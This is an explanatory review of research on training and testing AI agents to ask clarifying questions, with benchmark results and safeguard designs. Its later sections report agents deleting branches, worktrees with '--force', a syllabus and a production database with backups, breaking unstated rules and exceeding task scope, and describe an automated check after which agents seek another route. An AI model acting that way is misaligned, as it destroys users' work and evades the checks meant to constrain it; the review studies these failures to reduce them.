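Suppose someone asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. If both years are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The answer to "Which year?" removes all of it, so that question's information gain is 1 bit. "Could you provide more context?" may only get the reply "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward", in which case both years remain equally likely and the gain is 0.

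For open-ended requests, nobody can list every possible goal and reply to calculate this. But in training, researchers know what the simulated user wants, so they can measure how much a reply raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct result. This measure penalises misleading replies. A reply that makes the model certain of the wrong year reduces uncertainty but makes the correct year less probable.

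### How CIGAsk scores a question

The example of the table comes from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, which introduces a training method called CIGAsk. For each clarifying question, the method works as follows:

1. The model asks, "Which period are you asking about?"
2. GPT-4o, which plays the user and knows the intended meaning, replies that it is the end of 2019.
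3. A frozen copy of the model from the start of training calculates the probability of the correct answer, 73,260, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed.
4. The reward for the question is based on the difference log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. CIGAsk limits this difference to between −0.5 and 2, so that no single reply counts for too much, and then multiplies it by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42.

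This reward applies only when the model asks something, so a separate bonus is used to train it when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly. The final answer also gets a score for how well it matches the correct one. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

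Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B had learned to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that included clarification, but it still never asked for any. The table shows the results of training with the full method and with parts of the reward removed, with answer scores out of 100.

| Reward | Answer score | Score when the model asked | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
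|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| No bonus for when to ask | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| No information gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The bonus had the larger effect on how often the model asked. Without it, more questions failed, often because the model answered its own question. Information gain improved the answers that followed a question. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

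The model in the top row asked for clarification on 26 per cent of clear questions. Because only about 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would be about something that was already clear. The same training method worked better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous questions and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones.

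### Information gain for tool-using agents

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that handle simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. After each action the agent takes, a separate small model, the clarifier, reads the result and decides whether to ask the customer a question. The clarifier's reward is the change in the probability of a written description of the customer's whole goal, averaged over the description's tokens.

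Unlike CIGAsk, this method needs no labels for when to ask. Asking nothing scores 0, and a pointless question can score below 0 because the extra text may make the goal harder to predict. The method also calculates the probabilities with the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. When Li and colleagues tried that with CIGAsk, its answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7, but Deng and colleagues saw their reward rise steadily, so freezing may matter only for some methods.

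In tests that used only 165 tasks, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent and asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier with more than four times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, from 23.6 to 23.0 per cent.

Deng and colleagues also measured how much missing information affected one of the agents. It succeeded in 15.4 per cent of tasks with vague requests, 17.8 per cent with the clarifier and 18 per cent when it had the full goal from the start. The clarifier therefore made up nearly all of the loss caused by vague wording, but the agent still failed most tasks for other reasons. When a language model's rating of each question replaced information gain as the reward, success fell to 13.2 per cent, lower than with no questions at all. This is further evidence that rewarding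 questions for how good they look is a poor way to train a model to ask them.

### When more information doesn't help

A reply can reveal a lot about the user without helping the agent. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline the user prefers would not, even though the reply would be informative. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and a mathematical one, in which an agent has to guess the result of a coin toss and can ask about either the coin or an unrelated number from 1 to 8. The number provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the coin only 1 bit, but only the coin helps the agent guess.

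CLEAT therefore rewards the improvement in the result:

value of a question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on without it

The method estimates how much a question helps by running the same task several times from the same point in the conversation. In two runs the agent carries on by itself, and in the others the user first answers a question about a missing detail, chosen from a list of up to six. A small program called the controller learns to predict the difference in results between the two kinds of run, while the agent learns from the same runs. The estimates need regular updating because a question helps more as the agent gets better at using replies and less as it gets better at working alone.

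On IN3, a benchmark of vague and clear instructions, the trained Qwen3 4B asked before answering on 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. Across all the instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for the untrained model. When Huang and colleagues trained the model with their own versions of Deng's method and CollabLLM, it reached 66.7 and 67.9 per cent respectively.

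That comparison favours CLEAT somewhat, because the rival methods didn't have its list of possible questions. Giving the list to a standard training method raised its accuracy from 66.1 to 70.0 per cent, so the list accounts for only part of the advantage. In a more closely matched test, Huang and colleagues used information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions CLEAT tried during training. Scores fell by 0.8 to 11.7 points across all six settings, although the smallest differences are within the variation between runs.

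Deciding well when to ask did not ensure that the model learned everything it needed: on another benchmark, AskMind, it obtained all the missing information in only 34.9 per cent of tasks. CLEAT also ignores the user's time unless a benchmark includes a penalty for using it. Without that penalty, the controller asks whenever it predicts any improvement.

### Questions that users can answer

Running a task repeatedly to score each question takes a lot of computation in software work, where an agent may take dozens of steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided this by first studying which questions help. They removed information from reports of real software problems and measured how often an agent still fixed the problems. Removing details about the error itself seemed to reduce the agent's success most, although the ranking of the kinds of information was uncertain.

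They then compared questions that the full report answered and questions that it didn't. People who report a bug can usually share an error message but are unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run.

These findings became a reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for a coding agent before it starts work. The reward has four equal parts:

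- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The questions are specific to the problem and differ from one another.
- The user can answer them.
- They ask about the kinds of information that matter most.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user. The same agent did the coding in every case.

| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved (%) | Questions per problem |
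|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so their success rates are about the same. Its clearer advantage is that it asked about 40 per cent fewer questions. In one case, a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the fault and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from a feature of the typesetting system, which few users would know.

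Training without the reward for answerable questions cut the success rate to 24.4 per cent, barely better than asking no questions. Even with that reward, only about 37 per cent of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable, about the same as GPT-5's. Questions were judged answerable based on the full report, so a real user may have been able to answer some of the others.

### What simulated users leave out

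All of these methods learn from simulated users who know what they want and answer relevant questions correctly. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing GPT-4o, which played the user, with weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter model worked almost as well. With a 3-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7, and CIGAsk asked about only 46.2 per cent of ambiguous questions. The smaller model's reply matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases checked. When asked "Which period?", for example, it answered the 2019 fiscal year although the user meant the first to the second quarter. If real users often give mistaken replies, training on those replies could likewise make a model ask fewer good questions.

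A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that if the user reveals the goal in response to any question, the clarifier learns to ask vague questions that still earn a high reward. They therefore used a simulated user that gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

The datasets also contain the missing information from the start, so there is a definite answer to recover. CIGAsk needs labels showing which questions are ambiguous, and CLARITI learned from complete reports with parts removed. Real users may not have decided what they want, like the speaker who hasn't chosen a time to visit the exhibition, and a question may prompt them to decide. A reward based on recovering a fixed answer can't measure that benefit.

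### A trial with real users

Of these methods, only CollabLLM was tested with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM, and participants took 10.4 per cent less time than with the original model. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of".

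The model that was only instructed to ask questions did worse. Participants took longer with it than with the original model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A participant also said that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. CollabLLM may also ask too often. In a separate test on questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent for the original model, but also on 27.7 per cent of clear ones, up from 9.6 per cent.

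The trial suited a model that asks questions. Participants began with only a rough idea of what to write, so an assistant had a lot to find out. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, so an assistant that produced a good draft at once couldn't save them much time. The results are good evidence that questions help people develop a piece of writing, but they provide little evidence about short requests, where a user may want only a date or a name.

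## What agents do with incomplete instructions

An agent that misreads a request may take dozens of steps based on that misreading before the user sees anything, whereas a chatbot's user can reject a wrong answer in the next message. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to prepare a payroll from "the attendance file" when the user means the one for April. If the agent opens March's file instead, it can carry out every later step correctly and still get the wages wrong.

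The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of details an agent has to guess. If a task leaves five details open and the agent guesses each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, it gets all five right in about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming the guesses are independent. Some actions based on a wrong guess, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

Agents have one advantage over chatbots because they can look for missing information. An agent that lists the folder and finds only one attendance file doesn't need to ask. An agent's questions also cause more delay than a chatbot's, because a person who has handed over a long task has probably turned to something else, and the work may stop until they reply. An agent should therefore ask only about what it can't find out by itself.

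### Software problems with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 reports of real software problems, all of which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a short version of each report that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, including code excerpts and error messages. The agents worked under three conditions:

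- They had the full report.
- They had only the short version and could not ask anything.
- They had the short version and could question a simulated user who had the full report.

The researchers wanted to separate three abilities: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the reply.

To test how well the agents used replies, the researchers required them to ask questions, because they almost never did otherwise. All six models then solved more problems than with the short version alone. The largest gain was 74 per cent, which would take an agent from 20 solved problems to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the score it got with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Asking didn't reduce the work, as Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

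To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the short version of a report and let it decide whether to ask questions. One prompt mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear. Another stressed that asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of reports each model asked about.

| Model | Neutral prompt, short reports | Neutral prompt, full reports | Strong prompt, short reports | Strong prompt, full reports |
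|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek-V2 ask about almost nothing. Wording that works for one model may not work for another. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it may have missed questions that agents asked after looking at the code.

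Exploring the code first seems to lead to better questions. The two Claude Sonnet models did this and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and obtained only slightly more information. When it asked which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know. The same group later trained CLARITI to avoid such questions.

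The 74 per cent gain probably overstates how much asking would help in practice. Naturally vague reports tend to contain more code and error messages than GPT-4o's short versions, so there is less to ask about. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the person reporting a fault often doesn't.

### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

Ambig-SWE removed many details at once. Pu and colleagues removed one or two at a time, so that they could see which ones mattered. They sorted the missing information into four kinds:

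| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no length or audience |
| Constraint | Which limits, rules or methods apply | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | The background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team", when there are several teams |

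A language model went through clear tasks from three existing benchmarks and picked out details that someone could remove. It scored each detail as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and for how easily an agent could recover the value (guessability). The priority of a detail was

criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output filename that the user has to supply scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

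These scores are only a model's predictions, so Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each shortened task several times and classified it by what happened:

- If every attempt failed, the missing detail was outcome-critical.
- If some attempts succeeded and the results differed, the task was divergent.
- If every attempt reached the same successful result, the omission was benign.

They also discarded any shortened task that had become a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "Find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users. The final collection has 285 variants.

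This method fits the definition of an underspecified request better than a linguist's judgement of the sentence would, because it accounts for what the agent can find in its surroundings. It also makes the classification depend on which agents are tested. A stronger agent might recover a missing detail that the tested agents could not, which would change the omission from outcome-critical to benign.

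Of the 100 variants that involve choosing and using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5 per cent of those with one detail removed and 38.7 per cent of those with two removed. It solved all of the original tasks. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. When Claude could ask a simulated user questions, its score rose by 13.2 points with one detail removed and by 41.9 points with two.

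The starting score was 100 because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve. They also chose half of the variants from the outcome-critical class. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how much a forgotten detail hurts performance in ordinary use. The gain from asking is more informative because it compares results on the same variants, but some groups are small. The percentages imply 38 variants with one detail removed and 62 with two, so the 13.2 points amount to five tasks.

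Being able to ask questions raised Opus 4.5's score from 14 to 70 per cent on outcome-critical variants, but only from 73 to 77 per cent on divergent ones.

### Why vague wording can be worse than an omission

Pu and colleagues also compared deleting a detail from an instruction with replacing it with vague words. In one task, the full instruction is to colour the top cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, with the exact colour code given. The deleted version is just to change the background colour, and the vague version is to use "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 variants of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 per cent when the details were deleted and 19.2 per cent when vague words replaced them.

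Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas agents may notice when a detail is missing. This is plausible because "the file" implies that the hearer can tell which file the speaker means. An agent that finds a file matching the phrase has no sign that it is the wrong one. But the comparison involved only one model and doesn't show what the agent noticed.

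*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks, each with a complete instruction and six incomplete ones. Each model was combined with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). The paper's "context" includes the inputs that Pu and colleagues count separately. The table gives averages over all 20 combinations, in per cent.

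| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The two results are compatible if the researchers meant different things by unclear wording. An ambiguous goal in AM-Bench has several reasonable interpretations, so an agent that picks one will sometimes be right. The phrase "a specific shade of blue" narrows the choice a little, but still leaves far too many shades for a guess to succeed.

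Huang and colleagues also provide some evidence that agents notice omissions more easily. Nobody answered the agents' questions in their experiment, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by giving each run that asked a question the same system's average score with the complete instruction. With this adjustment, success rose by 24.1 points to 36.6 per cent for missing goals, overtaking ambiguous ones, which rose by only 6.6 points to 31.6 per cent. Vague wording may therefore do more harm than an omission mainly when the agent can ask questions, because the agent sees no reason to ask.

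### Asking too much and too little

The models Pu and colleagues tested differ widely in how often they ask. The table shows two of the three benchmarks, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question (%) | Tool tasks: gain | Coding tasks: runs with a question (%) | Coding tasks: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 32 | 81 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 32 | 11 | 0 |
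| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 26 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 21 | 0 | −1 |

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain, so many of its questions were probably unnecessary. Asking often did help on the coding tasks, where GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 per cent while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked, stayed at 79.

Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, as in the decision rule for when a system should ask. Pu and colleagues varied this burden by changing how the prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt described someone waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124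 and gained 16.7. Going from 124 to 186 questions thus added nearly 7 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only about 2. Telling an agent how busy the user is seems a simple way to get rid of the least useful questions.

### Unstated rules and unclear targets

The last row of the AM-Bench table is the most worrying. When the instruction left out the rules, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke the rules in over 95 per cent of runs. A user who checked only the finished work would not notice the violations.

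It would be unfair to call all of this misconduct, because Huang and colleagues had provided tools that gave access to protected information, and an agent could easily break a rule that nobody had told it about. Unlike a missing goal, a missing rule doesn't stop an agent from carrying on. But the result does show that agents seldom check for unstated rules. Even if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instruction, success would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 per cent.

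In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in maintenance tasks on running software, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared system. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

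Unclear targets did the most damage. Agents that acted hit the wrong target in 9.6 per cent of runs when the instruction named the target exactly, and in 75.1 per cent when it used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one". Agents were only a little less likely to act when the target was unclear, at 59.5 per cent compared with 70.9 per cent.

Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). Under the decision rule, agents should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but these agents responded only to missing information. Ji and colleagues point out that an unclear target suggests an obvious question ("Which branch?"), whereas danger alone doesn't. They tested fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful.

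The harness also affects how often agents ask. The small OpenAI model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5 per cent in another, OpenCode. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more often when the harness has a dedicated tool for asking the user.

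### Research agents that answer a different question

A research agent searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with citations. If it guesses wrong about what the user wants, it doesn't delete anything, but the mistake can be harder to spot because the user doesn't know what the right report would contain.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers put to such an agent, DR Tulu, over two weeks of their own work. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researchers revised the question and tried again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final version contained new information. In 45 per cent of these pairs the first version lacked scope, such as a period or a population, in 37 per cent it lacked precise terminology, and in 33 per cent it lacked preferences about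 the answer. Some lacked more than one. The pairs come only from questions that needed revising, so they don't show how often a first question is good enough.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and judged the answers against the original questions. On 500 questions about research, removing everything they could lowered GPT-5.4's score from 61.0 to 21.5 out of 100, and DR Tulu's from 79.1 to 29.4. Removing only the scope or the terminology lowered the scores less, and removing only the preferences lowered them least. The drops on the other two benchmarks were smaller but still large.

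The full removal barely changed how often the cited documents supported the agents' claims. The share fell from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and stayed low, at about 50 per cent, for DR Tulu. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu cited real evidence about the wrong patients, largely those who cough up blood, and its score halved.

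### Do stated assumptions make answers worse?

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that a question was incomplete. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't.

This doesn't mean that stating an assumption harms an answer. Agents are more likely to notice a large gap than a small one, and large gaps lower the score more, whatever the agent does. Suppose that small gaps lower a score by 10 points and large ones by 40, and that an agent states an assumption only when the gap is large. Its answers with stated assumptions will score 30 points lower than its other answers, even though stating the assumptions had no effect. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation.

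In one of their examples, they replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus" in a question about its trapping nets. DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two interpretations, and its score fell from 75 to 25. The agent could not recover the species, so leaving its interpretation unstated would not have helped.

A fair test would give the agent the same questions with and without an instruction to state its assumptions. Even then, a score for the finished report would not measure the benefit of letting the user spot a wrong assumption at the top and ask again.

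### Two requests to clean up

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, the copies of code on a shared server. The instruction was "clean up old branches", according to gu-log (2026), which summarises examples that Anthropic adapted from the log. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The instruction was underspecified because it fit both readings, and only the agent's reading affected other people's copies.

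The other case is a less clear example of underspecification. In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a programmer describes answering "yeah go ahead" to "clean up all worktrees". A worktree is a separate folder in which a programmer works on one branch. The agent deleted every one, including unfinished work that existed nowhere else. "All" covers every worktree, but "clean up" can mean removing only what is no longer needed, and the programmer hadn't thought about which was meant.

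The wording only partly explains the loss. The deletion command will not remove a worktree with unsaved changes unless it is run with the "--force" option. The agent had needed that option for the first folder, which was already gone, and then used it for the rest. Like the chatbot that kept its old distance measure after the user switched methods, the agent stuck with an earlier choice that was no longer appropriate.

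Other accidents have little to do with unclear requests. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes. The request to renumber pages clearly did not authorize this, and the agent attributed the deletion to carelessness.

The loss of a production database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 is harder to classify. Ji and colleagues treat it as a case of underspecification, because the user meant only a test system and the instruction didn't enforce that limit. But the agent said afterwards, "I violated every principle I was given" (quoted in the title of Live Science's article), which suggests that it disregarded rules it already had. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, clearer wording would not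 have prevented the loss.

### Plans, confirmations and ways back

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before each action. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands may be harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but someone who approves nearly everything can easily approve a harmful command out of habit. Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that approvals become a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

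Anthropic has therefore replaced most of these requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, after which the agent looks for another route. In the company's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. It is less suited to unclear instructions. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* quotes Anthropic's warning that the check may allow risky actions "if user intent is ambiguous". A program that can recognise that deleting branches is dangerous still can't always tell which branches the user meant. When the check blocks such a deletion, it would be better for the agent to ask the user than to look for another route.

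Confirmation works better if the agent reserves it for actions that are broad or hard to reverse, as Ji and colleagues recommend. Their results suggest which actions need it. When a task involved a single object, such as a branch or a file, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs. For tasks that went through shared systems, such as those that direct a website's traffic, the figures were 60 and 77 per cent.

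Showing a plan first lets the user correct several guesses at once, provided the plan is specific. The programmer approved "Clean up all worktrees" without seeing the problem, which would have been harder to miss in "Delete these 29 folders, including four with unsaved changes". There is little direct evidence on how well showing a plan works. When Pu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 plan before acting, it asked questions in 80 per cent of runs instead of 73, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Those plans were for the agent's own use, so the experiment doesn't show what users would have caught.

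Reversible defaults help even if nobody notices the ambiguity in time. An agent can move old branches to an archive instead of deleting them, or leave out "--force" and let the command fail. Baude got the lecture notes back because Dropbox had kept copies. Being able to undo an action reduces the harm of a wrong guess, so under the decision rule the agent can guess more often and ask less.

The copies have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the database and its backups. Someone also has to notice the mistake while the copies still exist, which is easy with a missing folder but not with a payroll based on the wrong month. An undo button doesn't help once the wages have been paid or the email has reached the wrong Anna. Before actions like these, the agent should show exactly what it is about to send and to whom, and wait for an answer.
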